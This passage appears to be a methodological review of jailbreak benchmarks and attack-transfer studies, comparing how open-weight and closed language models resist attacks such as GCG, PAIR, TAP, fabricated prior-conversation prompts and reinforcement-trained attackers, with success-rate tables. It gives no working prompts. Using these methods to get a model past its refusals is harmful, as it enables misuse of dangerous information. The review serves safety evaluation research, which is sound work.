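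*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* includes eight open-weight models and no closed ones. The organisers began with the chat models available from one hosting service and ranked them by recent downloads. They took at most one model per company in each of two size classes. They left out closed models because they wanted control over who stored their secret test prompts, and because the terms of closed services may forbid this kind of testing. They plan to add closed models in later versions.

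The attacker in this benchmark sends one prompt and reads one reply. The organisers chose 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories, and sent each one plainly and then in versions rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. They don't publish the prompts or name the techniques, partly so that developers can't train models to pass the test. The results include 11 of the 12 attacks, because the automatic judge couldn't handle the replies to the other one.

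On average, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one. The increase averaged about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models. Three of the five larger models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it.

It isn't clear why. The models may have recognised the jailbreak techniques, but they may have failed to interpret the rewritten requests, or the judge may have failed to interpret the replies. Equal access doesn't ensure that an attack tests the same thing in every model. An encoded request tests refusal only if the model can decode it, so a weak model may look robust because it can't decode the request.

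The judge makes the exact percentages hard to interpret. In a check against human labels, it passed 16.4% of the unsafe responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. If it made errors at those rates throughout the benchmark, and a share *p* of the responses was really unsafe, the measured rate would be

0.836p + 0.379(1 − p) = 0.379 + 0.457p

This rate can't be lower than 37.9%, yet the measured rates were 11.08% and 18.65%. The judge must therefore have made far fewer false alarms on the benchmark's responses than on the sample used to check it, perhaps because many of the responses were plain refusals. Fewer false alarms make the benchmark's results more reliable, but the mismatch means nobody can use the published error rates to correct them.

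Attackers had the same access to all eight models, but much less than someone who downloads the models would have. DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows why a low score against fixed prompts isn't evidence of general resistance. Researchers at FAR.AI used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft harmful requests for their own leaderboard and to write sample answers that helped them score other models.

#### FAR.AI's leaderboard of closed models

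*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) covers only closed models. The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as role-play framings and text encodings, mostly from public sources. They randomly combined these into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester put together another 500 by hand. The attacks targeted 72 requests in each of five threat domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

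The researchers call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. They estimated how much an attacker using their tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak by random search. The table shows the results from July 2026. The cost limit for the two strongest models comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

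| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

Expert guidance raised the share of attacks that were universal jailbreaks from 6.3% with random attacks to 77% for Grok 4.5, and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The cost estimates assume random search, so a skilled attacker would probably pay much less. They are also specific to FAR.AI's tools, and the announcement describes them as a measure of how hard a jailbreak is to find, not as a market price.

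The counts of universal jailbreaks may well be too low. A response counted as harmful only if three automatic judges agreed, and this procedure missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks identified by human labels. If it missed the same share of successes for every attack, an attack that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73%, below the 75% threshold. In biology, where the judges missed 33%, even an attack that always worked would score only about 67%. The misses can't have been spread that evenly, since the researchers found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3, but a model with a count of zero in that domain could still have some that the judges missed.

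The announcement also claims more than the technical report when it says that $58 was enough for an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. Timm and colleagues give $58 as the average cost of finding a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and they report that none of the expert-guided attacks was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology. The estimated cost for the cyber domain alone was $24.

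Timm and colleagues use only attacks fixed in advance, excluding any method that searches for a better prompt by using the target's replies or internal data. This rules out GCG and, by the same definition, PAIR and TAP. They give cost as the reason, and they note that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The exclusion therefore leaves the most doubt about the two models for which they found no universal jailbreaks.

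Unequal access can't explain the ranking of the four models, since all of them received the same kinds of prompts through an API. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a lower reasoning setting in the first round of screening, but the researchers expect this to make a model easier to jailbreak, so it shouldn't have helped those two models. The test ranks the safeguards of each product, including any filters the provider runs, so a provider may do better because of its filters rather than because its model is better at refusing.

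FAR.AI argues that an attacker who fails on one model will try others, so overall security depends on the least secure capable model the attacker can access. That argument also applies to open-weight models, but the leaderboard doesn't include any. The prefilling attack on Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that attackers may have access to a less secure model than any on the leaderboard.

### The same index for filtered and unfiltered models

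*Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Safety Index on 1 December, which puts open-weight and closed models on one scale. The index comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, and had results for 56 models at launch. It combines four public evaluations with a new one, AA-Safety-Adversarial, which tests whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques.

The score is a weighted average of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would come first. Because the score includes them, two models can have different scores even if attackers succeed equally often on both.

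The firm aims to simulate "how a motivated actor could engage with each model". It tests closed models through their developers' APIs and runs open-weight models on its own computers without safety classifiers. An attack that works through an API can't require the target's weights, so the adversarial test shouldn't disadvantage open-weight models by subjecting them to direct gradient attacks. But a closed model's score can include refusals by its provider's filters, while an open-weight model has to rely on its own refusal training.

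Leaving out the classifiers is realistic, but it is only the easiest of the changes that open weights allow. The index therefore gives the attacker of an open-weight model somewhat more freedom than an API user has, but much less than the weights make possible.

Artificial Analysis also distinguishes refusals by the API from refusals by the model, which helps readers see where a closed model's score comes from. But readers still can't tell how the model would have responded to the requests that the API blocked. Suppose an API blocks 30% of harmful requests, and the model refuses another 50% and complies with the remaining 20%. Without the API's filters, the model might have refused all of the blocked requests or complied with all of them, so its compliance rate could be anything from 20% to 50%. If an open-weight model complied with 35%, the closed product would be safer against these prompts,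 but nobody could tell which model had the better refusal training.

### Which rankings survive the access objection?

The table below gives a judgement on each comparison. HarmBench and ReMiss do not include a ranking across open-weight and closed models, so the judgement for these two papers concerns a ranking that readers might derive from the published results.

| Comparison | Access to open-weight models | Access to closed models | Does a ranking of open-weight against closed models survive? |
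|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues | Weights, probabilities and text | Text replies and transferred attacks; eight of 16 methods left blank | Not if it averages all available results. The shared attacks allow a rough comparison of resistance to prompts, but GCG-Transfer favours models that weren't surrogates, and some closed models have filters. |
| JailbreakBench, by Chao and colleagues | Weights, probabilities and text | Probabilities and text, with GCG strings transferred from Vicuna | Mostly. The order by average success rate is the same without GCG. The order under full access is unknown. |
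| ReMiss, by Xie and colleagues | Probabilities while developing the attack, then finished prompts | Finished prompts from other models | No. The success rates on GPT-4o and on the open-weight models come from different procedures. |
| *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* | One prompt and one reply | No closed models | There is no such ranking. Access is equal among the eight open-weight models. |
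| AI Security Leaderboard, by Timm and colleagues | No open-weight models | Fixed prompts through an API | There is no such ranking. Unequal access doesn't explain the order of the closed products. |
| Safety Index, by Artificial Analysis | Prompts, with no safety classifiers | Prompts through the developer's API, with its filters | Yes, as a comparison of how products respond to prompts. No, as a comparison of refusal training or of resistance to everything that open weights allow. |

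## How much success is lost when an attack is transferred?

Published losses in success rate range from about 10 percentage points to nearly 100. They depend on the attack, the two models, what counts as a success and which success rates researchers compare. For closed models, researchers can usually compare only an attack's success on the surrogate with its success on the target, so the loss combines the effect of access with other differences between the two models.

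HarmBench's 8.8-point gap between direct and transferred GCG is measured on the same 19 targets, but four of those targets are the surrogates. If the two methods did equally well on those four, the gap on the other 15 averaged about 11 points. Even a poorly fitting string may have worked on the models without specific safety training.

### The first results and a challenge to them

Zou and colleagues tested GCG in 2023 on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests they published with the attack. One string optimised on Vicuna-7B worked on 98 of 100 new requests to the same model. For the transfer test, they optimised strings on 25 requests, then sent the strings to closed models with 388 other requests. They counted any reasonable attempt at the task as a success.

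| What the attacker added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The better of two strings from Vicuna models | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| One string from Vicuna and Guanaco models | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four strings | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

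With a single string, the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 is 51 to 64 percentage points below the 98% on Vicuna-7B, but the gap is only about 11 points if the attacker can try four strings. The attack had even more chances to succeed on PaLM 2, because the researchers generated eight replies to each prompt and needed only one success.

One of the four strings was the other three joined together. It worked on 79.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 but only 24.2% of those to GPT-4, which often failed to interpret the long input and replied with a request for clarification. A transferred attack can therefore fail even when the target model doesn't refuse.

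In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the procedure on 13 open-weight models. They used three of the same groups of surrogates and optimised three strings on each. They then measured how much a string raised the success rate compared with the plain request. The average increase was zero for Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and one version of Starling-7B. Some strings worked on MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B. Strings optimised on either Llama-2-7B or Llama-2-13B didn't transfer to the other.

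Several differences between the studies help explain the results. Meade and colleagues used a more varied selection of 50 AdvBench requests, because the original collection was repetitive (25 requests contained the word "bomb"). They judged replies with Llama Guard, whereas Zou and colleagues searched replies for typical refusal phrases. They also tested more open-weight models whose developers had used human or automated preferences in safety training. They averaged results over three strings, while Zou and colleagues reported the better of two or the combined success of four.

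Meade and colleagues write that their findings don't contradict the earlier ones. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They objected to the claim that such strings work on models in general. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) gave the journal version a milder title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*.

Direct attacks often failed in their study too. Strings optimised on Llama-2-13B raised the success rate on that model by an average of only 4 points, so there was very little success to lose in a transfer, which makes the access gap look small. This was probably due more to the search than to the model family. Zou and colleagues, with their more lenient judge, had found a string that worked on 84% of new requests to Llama-2-7B. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) later succeeded on every request to Llama-2-7B by optimising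 a separate string for each, while GCG reached 54% in the same test.

The loss also depends on whether a string has to work on one request or many. *Can Reinforcement Learning Unlock the Hidden Dangers in Aligned Large Language Models?* (2024) optimised GCG strings on Vicuna and tested them on Mistral. The success rate fell from 99% to 51% for strings made for a single request, but only from 98% to 87% on new requests for a string made for a whole set. Having to work on many requests may also make a string less dependent on the details of one model.

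### How much can queries to the target recover?

Hayase and colleagues tested attacks in which the attacker can check candidate strings against the target model during the search. Their task was harder than an ordinary jailbreak because the model had to output one of 574 harmful strings exactly, under greedy decoding. Requiring an exact match also meant that they didn't need a judge. The table shows the results for three attacks on Vicuna-7B.

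| How the attacker found the prompt | Success on Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|
| Optimised it on Vicuna-13B and sent it unchanged | 0% |
| Shortlisted candidates with Vicuna-13B, then chose by Vicuna-7B's own loss | 38.8% |
| Used Vicuna-7B for both steps | 79.1% |

Queries recovered about half of the points lost in the transfer (38.8 of 79.1). The attacker lost the rest by making the shortlist with the wrong model. The last row requires Vicuna-7B's weights, so it can serve as a white-box reference, although the program ranked candidates by loss without using gradients.

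Hayase and colleagues ran GCG with the surrogate's gradients and the target's true loss, and compared it with ordinary white-box GCG. In the white-box attacks, larger Vicuna models were harder to attack, and Llama-2-7B was harder than any of them. Attacks on Vicuna-33B worked almost as well with Vicuna-13B's gradients as with its own. Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B were poor substitutes for each other, even though they belong to the same family. Hayase and colleagues suggest that the two larger models are more alike.

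Strings from Vicuna-13B could still jailbreak Vicuna-7B despite the zero in the table, which counts only exact string matches. A model can comply with a request without matching a string exactly. AutoDAN jailbreaks many models but produced only one of the 574 strings on Vicuna-7B.

Access to the target's probabilities can also make up for a surrogate that would be useless in an ordinary transfer. Hayase and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct using a version of Mistral-7B that had no safety training, and so no refusals for an optimised prompt to overcome. They used Mistral to shortlist candidates and chose between them by GPT-3.5's own loss. This produced 86% of the strings at a cost of at most 20 cents each, though not all of this success came from the search, since the starting prompt alone produced 28%.

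### What predicts transfer?

In their study of model similarity, Angell and colleagues collected ten replies to each prompt from each model. GPT-4o-mini scored the replies from 0 to 1 using the instructions from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that checks both whether the model refused and whether its reply is useful. A prompt's strength was its average score on the surrogate. The prompt counted as a success on the target if the best of the target's ten replies scored at least 0.5.

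They summarised each pair of models with AUROC, the probability that a prompt that works on the target was stronger on the surrogate than a prompt that fails on the target. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the surrogate predicts success on the target no better than chance, and 1 means that it always distinguishes the successful prompts from the failures. AUROC was more closely related to the models' similarity among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

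AUROC doesn't measure how much success an attack loses when it is transferred. If only 1% of the prompts work on the target, but these were the strongest 1% on the surrogate, the AUROC is a perfect 1. The study is therefore better evidence about which prompts will transfer than about how many will.

The experiment that trained surrogates to imitate their targets is more informative about the loss. In one of the three pairs, this training raised Qwen-2.5-14B's similarity to Gemma-2-27B from 0.28 to 0.42, where 1 means complete agreement. Attacks then transferred better, and Gemma's refusal training can't explain the improvement because Gemma hadn't changed.

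Some evidence suggests that similarity matters for closed models too. *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (2026), which covers models that accept images, used surrogates from the target's own developer where possible, such as Qwen2-VL-7B for the closed Qwen-VL-Max. Attacks transferred better with these pairings than with random ones. Models from one company may share safety training as well as ways of representing text, so the result doesn't show which kind of similarity helped.

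### Newer attacks on closed models

In their transfer test, Xu and colleagues optimised one string on Vicuna-7B using 25 AdvBench requests, then tried it on a larger set that included those 25. They checked the replies for refusal phrases, then had GPT-4 Turbo and finally human reviewers judge them. The string succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8% to GPT-4 Turbo, 6% to Gemini 1.5 Flash and 4% to Gemini 2 Flash. A GCG string made in the same way succeeded on 30%, 0%, 4% and 0%, respectively. Their method's advantage over GCG was 52 percentage points on GPT-3.5 Turbo and at most 8 on the other models, all of which were already old when the paper appeared.

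Attacks in ordinary language have transferred better than GCG to more recent models. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares several attacks using the same surrogate (Qwen3-8B), requests (AdvBench) and targets. The researchers sent the targets only prompts that had worked on Qwen3-8B. GCG's prompts succeeded 2.0% of the time on OpenAI's o4-mini and 2.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. PAIR's reached 18.7% and 27.3%, and those from the researchers' own method reached 64.0% and 71.3%.

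*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) also reports high success rates on some closed models. The attack is an invented conversation, including the assistant's earlier replies, that leads up to a harmful request. A program repeatedly rewrites the conversation based on the target's text replies. The attacker doesn't need the weights, but does need an API that accepts a conversation the model never had.

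The researchers used 50 requests from HarmBench. GPT-OSS-120B scored replies from 0 to 5, where 4 means nearly complete instructions that a competent person could use with modest extra work, and 5 means a detailed guide that a novice could follow. The researchers sent 40 attacks that had scored 5 on GPT-OSS-120B itself, unchanged, to five closed models.

| Target | Scored 4 or 5 | Scored 5 |
|---|---|---|
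| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15% | 5% |

All 40 attacks had scored 5 on the surrogate, so the success rate there was 100% in both columns. On GPT-4o mini, the rate was 10 percentage points lower when scores of 4 and 5 were counted as successes, and 72.5 points lower when only scores of 5 were. Most of the attacks still obtained harmful answers from GPT-4o mini, but the answers were usually less complete.

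The choice of attacks probably exaggerates the loss a little. GPT-OSS-120B was both the surrogate and the judge, and some of the 40 attacks may have received their top score through a judging error that didn't recur on another model. With 40 attacks, a rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 14 points, which is too small to explain the difference between the Claude models and the other three.

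#### The same loss without gradients

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues also transferred attacks between four open-weight models. The table gives the percentage of attacks that scored at least 4. Bold entries come from attacks developed on the target itself, with up to 100 attempts per request.

| Attack developed on | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | **100** | 16 | 64 | 2 |
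| GPT-OSS-20B | 82 | **100** | 70 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92 | 8 | **100** | 6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70 | 72 | 46 | **90** |

Each column shows how much success an attacker loses on one target by developing the attack on another model. On GPT-OSS-120B, the loss is between 66 and 88 points, even though no attack used gradients at any stage. Some of the loss comes from having fewer attempts, but attacks developed on GPT-OSS-120B succeeded on 40% of requests within ten attempts, compared with at most 24% for attacks from other models. Much of the loss comes from not adapting the attack to the target, and an attacker needs only the target's text replies to adapt it.

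A single transfer result can be misleading. Attacks on GPT-OSS-20B succeeded 8% of the time when they were developed on Llama 3.1 70B, 72% when they were developed on GPT-OSS-120B, and 100% when they were developed on GPT-OSS-20B itself. If GPT-OSS-20B had been a closed model and researchers had used only Llama as a surrogate, it would have looked very robust.

### Why might ordinary language transfer better?

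GCG picks tokens for their effect on the surrogate's probabilities, regardless of what the tokens mean, and they may not have the same effect on another model. An attack in ordinary language works at least partly through its meaning. Any capable model can follow a role-play or a made-up technical problem, so the same prompt may mislead two models even if they differ internally.

An experiment by Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues supports this explanation. On their four open-weight models, the final request alone succeeded 37.5% of the time on average. Putting the whole invented conversation into a single message raised this to 73.5%, and sending it as separate turns raised it to 97.5%. Much of the attack's strength therefore came from content that other models can also read.

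GCG's loss covers only the opening of a reply, while the judge in *ContextualJailbreak* scored the whole answer. A prompt selected for complete harmful answers may be more likely to produce them on other models. Closed providers can also filter out GCG's nonsense strings more easily than ordinary sentences.

The comparison is imperfect because the studies gave attacks different numbers of attempts and researchers usually put the most work into tuning their own method. Ordinary-language attacks can also fit their surrogate too closely, as the 2% transfer from Qwen3-8B to GPT-OSS-120B suggests. *JailBound* (2026) points to a similar risk with optimisation in general. It compared two ways of optimising prompts on Qwen2.5-14B, and the prompts that exploited the surrogate most aggressively transferred less well overall.

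### Why did the transfer fail?

A transfer can fail because the target is robust, the surrogate is too dissimilar, or a known prompt is blocked, and sometimes for more than one of these reasons. These causes are hard to tell apart in the low rates on Claude. Zou and colleagues noticed that Anthropic's chat interface seemed to filter prompts before the model saw them, while its API didn't. They also got past Claude 2 in some cases by adding a step earlier in the conversation, so although the string failed on its own, the model couldn't necessarily resist every attack containing it.

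Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues attribute Claude's later results to Anthropic's safety training. That is plausible, especially since they had just developed the attacks, so Anthropic had probably not blocked those exact prompts. But their surrogate was an OpenAI model, and its similarity to the OpenAI targets may have helped the attacks on them. In *JailBound*, which used a Qwen surrogate, success rates against OpenAI's models were in the lowest range, as were those against Anthropic's. The attacks and model versions differed, so this only weakly suggests that similarity affected OpenAI's results. Claude resisted attacks developed on either surrogate well, which fits the safety training explanation better, but neither surrogate came from Anthropic.

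An experiment could separate the explanations by changing one factor at a time and keeping the target the same. The success rates below are invented.

| Attack on the same target | Success rate | Likely reason for the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Published strings | 2% | |
| New strings, made with the same method and surrogate | 20% | The provider had blocked the published strings |
| New strings from a surrogate trained to imitate the target's harmless answers | 45% | The original surrogate was too dissimilar |
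| Direct attack | 80% | The imitation was incomplete, or the attack needed to adapt to the target |

In this example, blocking accounts for 18 points and dissimilarity for at least 25. Only the remaining 20% of requests, on which even the direct attack fails, are evidence that the target can resist an attacker who has the weights. If the target were robust, all four rates would be low. An outsider can run the first three tests on a closed model, but could learn from them only that the direct rate is probably 45% or more.

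The experiment needs several strings in each row because the search is unreliable. When Meade and colleagues optimised three strings on two Llama-2 models together, two of the strings obtained no harmful answers from either model. The experiment also needs a control, because the extra training could itself change how hard the surrogate is to attack. Researchers could train another copy of the surrogate to imitate an unrelated model, then check that strings optimised on that copy don't work equally well. A filter that catches all nonsense text would block new strings as well as old ones, which would look like robustness in the first three rows. Repeating the tests with ordinary-language attacks would help detect this.

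Zou and colleagues proposed the imitation step in 2023 to test whether Claude and GPT-4 were really more robust than GPT-3.5, or only seemed so because Vicuna imitated ChatGPT more closely. The second explanation was already hard to reconcile with their own results, because the strings with the highest average success on closed models came from a Llama model trained on Claude's outputs, not ChatGPT's.

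### Why old prompts make new models look safe

Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about their attack before publishing it, and expected their examples to stop working. Meade and colleagues drew no conclusions from their tests of closed models, partly because those models might have received undisclosed fixes.

A stored collection of prompts would favour new models even if nobody ever blocked a prompt. Suppose two equally robust models each comply with 10% of 1,000 possible prompts, and whether a prompt works on one is unrelated to whether it works on the other. If someone tests the older model and saves the 100 prompts that worked, those prompts succeed 100% of the time on the older model but only about 10% of the time on the newer one. The newer model looks ten times as safe because the collector selected prompts that worked on the older one.

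In tests by Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues, older hand-written jailbreaks succeeded on 100% of requests to Qwen3-8B and 8% of requests to GPT-OSS-120B. With attacks developed on each model, the rates were 100% and 90%. GPT-OSS-120B was still harder to attack and required many more attempts, but the old prompts greatly exaggerated the difference. Qwen3-8B's result also shows that a recent model can remain vulnerable to old prompts. A high success rate with a stored collection is therefore still a clear sign of vulnerability, while a low rate may reflect only the collection's age.

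## Does fuller access always give a stronger attack?

When researchers run several attacks on the same open-weight model, the attacks that use more access do not consistently succeed more often. The usual objection to comparing open-weight and closed models assumes that they do. According to this objection, open-weight models look worse than they are because attackers have more access to them.

### What the argument guarantees

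Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, gave advice on testing defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine learning system err. Most of their examples come from image classification. They call white-box attacks a "strict super-set" of black-box attacks and conclude that white-box attacks should do better. This conclusion, like the bound on model B's worst case, holds only for the best attack available with each kind of access, so it doesn't imply that GCG succeeds more often than PAIR.

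For attacks that change only the prompt, access affects how easily someone can find a jailbreak, not whether one exists. If a string found with gradients makes a model comply, it also works for someone with only black-box access who types it. With unlimited time, both attackers would succeed on the same requests. Access to the weights shortens the search, but a poor search method can waste that advantage.

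Image attacks are also easier to compare than jailbreaks. In the tests Carlini and colleagues focus on, every attacker chooses from the same set of images, those that differ from the original by no more than a fixed amount. GCG and PAIR choose from different sets of prompts. GCG leaves the request unchanged and adds a string of tokens, while PAIR rewrites the whole prompt. PAIR can therefore find prompts that GCG could never produce, however good its gradients were.

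### Masked gradients

When a gradient-free attack beats a gradient-based one, the gradient-based attack often needs improvement, according to Carlini and colleagues. They also consider the result strong evidence of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients don't lead an attacker towards inputs that would work, even though such inputs exist. Some defences cause this by accident, for example by adding randomness or a step that has no useful gradient.

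A simple case is a model that computes a score *z* and converts it to a probability of compliance, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope of *p* with respect to *z* is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at z = 0 but about 0.000000002 at z = −20, too small to be of much use to an attacker trying to increase *p*. The model still complies if some input raises *z* far enough. The attacker can recover the gradient from the same model by minimising −log *p* instead, which has a slope of −(1 − p), close to −1 at z = −20.

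Attackers can also bypass gradient masking by estimating gradients from many queries, or by building the attack on a similar model without the defence. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend testing every defence with gradient-free and transferred attacks as well as direct gradient attacks. They also advise comparing results input by input, because two attacks with the same average may succeed on different inputs. The gradient-free attack should succeed on very few inputs where the gradient attack fails.

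Gradient masking should harm GCG less than most image attacks. GCG uses gradients only to make a shortlist of candidates, then calculates the true loss of each one. If the gradients were useless, the shortlist would be about as good as a random one, and GCG would become a slower random search. Masked gradients are therefore only one possible reason when GCG loses to a query-only attack.

### GCG against query-only attacks in HarmBench

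HarmBench has GCG results for 19 open-weight models, which Mazeika and colleagues also tested with PAIR, TAP, hand-written jailbreak templates and plain requests. GCG had the highest average success rate of the five, at 54%, followed by TAP at 51%, PAIR at 46%, the hand-written templates at 34% and plain requests at 29%.

TAP nevertheless beat GCG on five of the 19 models, and PAIR also beat GCG on three of those five. The table shows all five, along with three of the models on which GCG did best.

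| Model | GCG | PAIR | TAP | Hand-written templates | Plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32.5% | 9.3% | 9.3% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 37.5% | 14.5% | 13.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Vicuna 7B | 65.5% | 53.5% | 51.0% | 39.0% | 24.3% |
| Starling 7B | 66.0% | 58.3% | 68.5% | 60.2% | 57.0% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 57.5% | 56.8% | 66.5% | 61.2% | 61.3% |
| Orca 2 7B | 46.0% | 57.3% | 57.0% | 39.2% | 39.0% |
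| Orca 2 13B | 50.7% | 55.8% | 59.5% | 42.4% | 44.5% |
| R2D2 | 5.5% | 48.0% | 60.8% | 13.6% | 14.2% |

GCG's advantage was greatest on the Llama 2 models, whose developers had trained them against several rounds of human-written attacks. Its success rate there was at least twice that of PAIR or TAP. It had no such advantage on SOLAR and the Orca models, whose developers hadn't specifically trained them for safety.

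On SOLAR and R2D2, GCG did worse than no attack. SOLAR complied with 85% of plain requests that came with background material, such as a description of a person to be deceived, but with only 73% after GCG added its string. When a model already complies with most requests, a string of meaningless tokens can raise compliance only a little and may interfere with how the model processes the request.

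Other attacks that need the weights did much worse than GCG. Three gradient-based methods, PEZ, GBDA and UAT, averaged between 29% and 31% on the same 19 models, hardly better than plain requests and below the hand-written templates. A fourth, AutoPrompt, reached 44%, slightly below PAIR. If a benchmark had used any of these four as its only white-box attack, access to the weights would have seemed to be no help.

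The comparison may also understate what query-only attacks can do. PAIR and TAP normally use closed models to write and judge prompts. To save money, Mazeika and colleagues used the open-weight Mixtral 8x7B instead, and they acknowledge that this can make the attacks less effective.

### Three levels of access on seven models

In their study of how system prompts affect jailbreaks, Park and colleagues ran one attack from each level of access on seven open-weight models. They used PAIR as the black-box attack, the random search by Andriushchenko and colleagues, which uses token probabilities, as the grey-box attack, and AutoDAN as the white-box attack. The table gives success rates on 50 requests with no added system prompt.

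| Model | PAIR (black-box) | Random search (grey-box) | AutoDAN (labelled white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 2% | 16% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 88% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 90% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 92% | 86% |
| Mistral-7B | 16% | 98% | 8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 36% | 96% | 82% |

The grey-box attack beat AutoDAN, the white-box attack, on six of the seven models. On Llama-3-8B, it succeeded on 44 of 50 requests, while AutoDAN succeeded on none. PAIR beat AutoDAN only on Mistral-7B, by eight requests to four, which is too small a difference to mean much.

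These reversals can't be evidence of masked gradients, because AutoDAN recombines hand-written prompts and doesn't use gradients. The random search also begins with a carefully written template, so its lead over AutoDAN may come mostly from the template. The "white-box" and "grey-box" labels describe the access an attack requires and are a poor guide to how strong it is.

Llama-2-7B was the only model on which AutoDAN beat the grey-box attack, and that result depended on the system prompt. Park and colleagues used the system prompt to give the model five personalities and reused the attack prompts they had already made. With the conscientious personality, the grey-box attack succeeded on 58% of requests and AutoDAN on 16%. With the neurotic one, the rates were 44% and 18%. AutoDAN stayed slightly ahead with the other three.

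Different teams can also get very different results from the same attack. Park and colleagues measured 8% for AutoDAN on Mistral-7B, while HarmBench reported 71.5% on the same version of the model. The requests and judges differed, but Park and colleagues' judge could recognise a jailbreak of this model, since it passed 98% of the grey-box attempts. For the grey-box attack on Llama-2-7B, Park and colleagues measured 0% on the 100 JailbreakBench requests, while the benchmark's own researchers had reported 90%. The two teams may have started the search from different strings. Seeing only one of these results could lead a reader to the wrong conclusion about the model, and about whether more access helps.

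### A newer black-box attack

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a black-box attack can outdo GCG. Its attack, Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), needs only text from the target. An attacker language model writes prompts, and a judge scores the target's replies. Unlike PAIR, which keeps its attacker model fixed, IHO then trains the attacker to prefer the prompts that led to more harmful replies, and repeats the process with the improved attacker.

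The table compares IHO with expanded versions of GCG and PAIR on 60 requests. Each attack had 512 scored replies per request, and one sufficiently harmful reply counted as a success. The last three models had extra training against jailbreaks.

| Target | GCG (white-box) | PAIR (black-box) | IHO (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85% | 83% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 68% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 33% | 73% |
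| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 0% | 5% | 62% |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 10% | 5% | 55% |
| Llama model with continuous adversarial training | 2% | 15% | 57% |

IHO had the highest rate on all six, although its lead over GCG on Qwen2.5-7B was only about one request. An attack with no learning, which scrambles words, changes capital letters and tries again, also beat GCG on the ordinary Llama 3 8B. It reached 73% on that model but only 50% on Qwen2.5-7B.

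Equal numbers of scored replies don't make the budgets equal, because the count leaves out GCG's search and IHO's training. The training used 15,360 replies in each of six cycles, or about 1,500 in total for each of the 60 requests. But IHO also did well on 40 requests it hadn't trained on. It succeeded on 80% of them against Llama 3 8B, compared with 60% for GCG, and on 72% against the version with Circuit Breakers, where GCG again had no success.

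A more serious concern is that the judge that scored the results had also guided IHO's training, so IHO could have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Many attempts make such mistakes more important. If a judge wrongly accepts a share ε of harmless replies, the chance of at least one false success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − ε)^n

With ε at 0.1% and 512 attempts, this is about 40%. Limbach and colleagues checked the held-out results with a second judge, and IHO's success rate on the Circuit Breakers model fell from 72% to 60%. The exact rate is uncertain, but judge error is unlikely to explain the whole lead over GCG.

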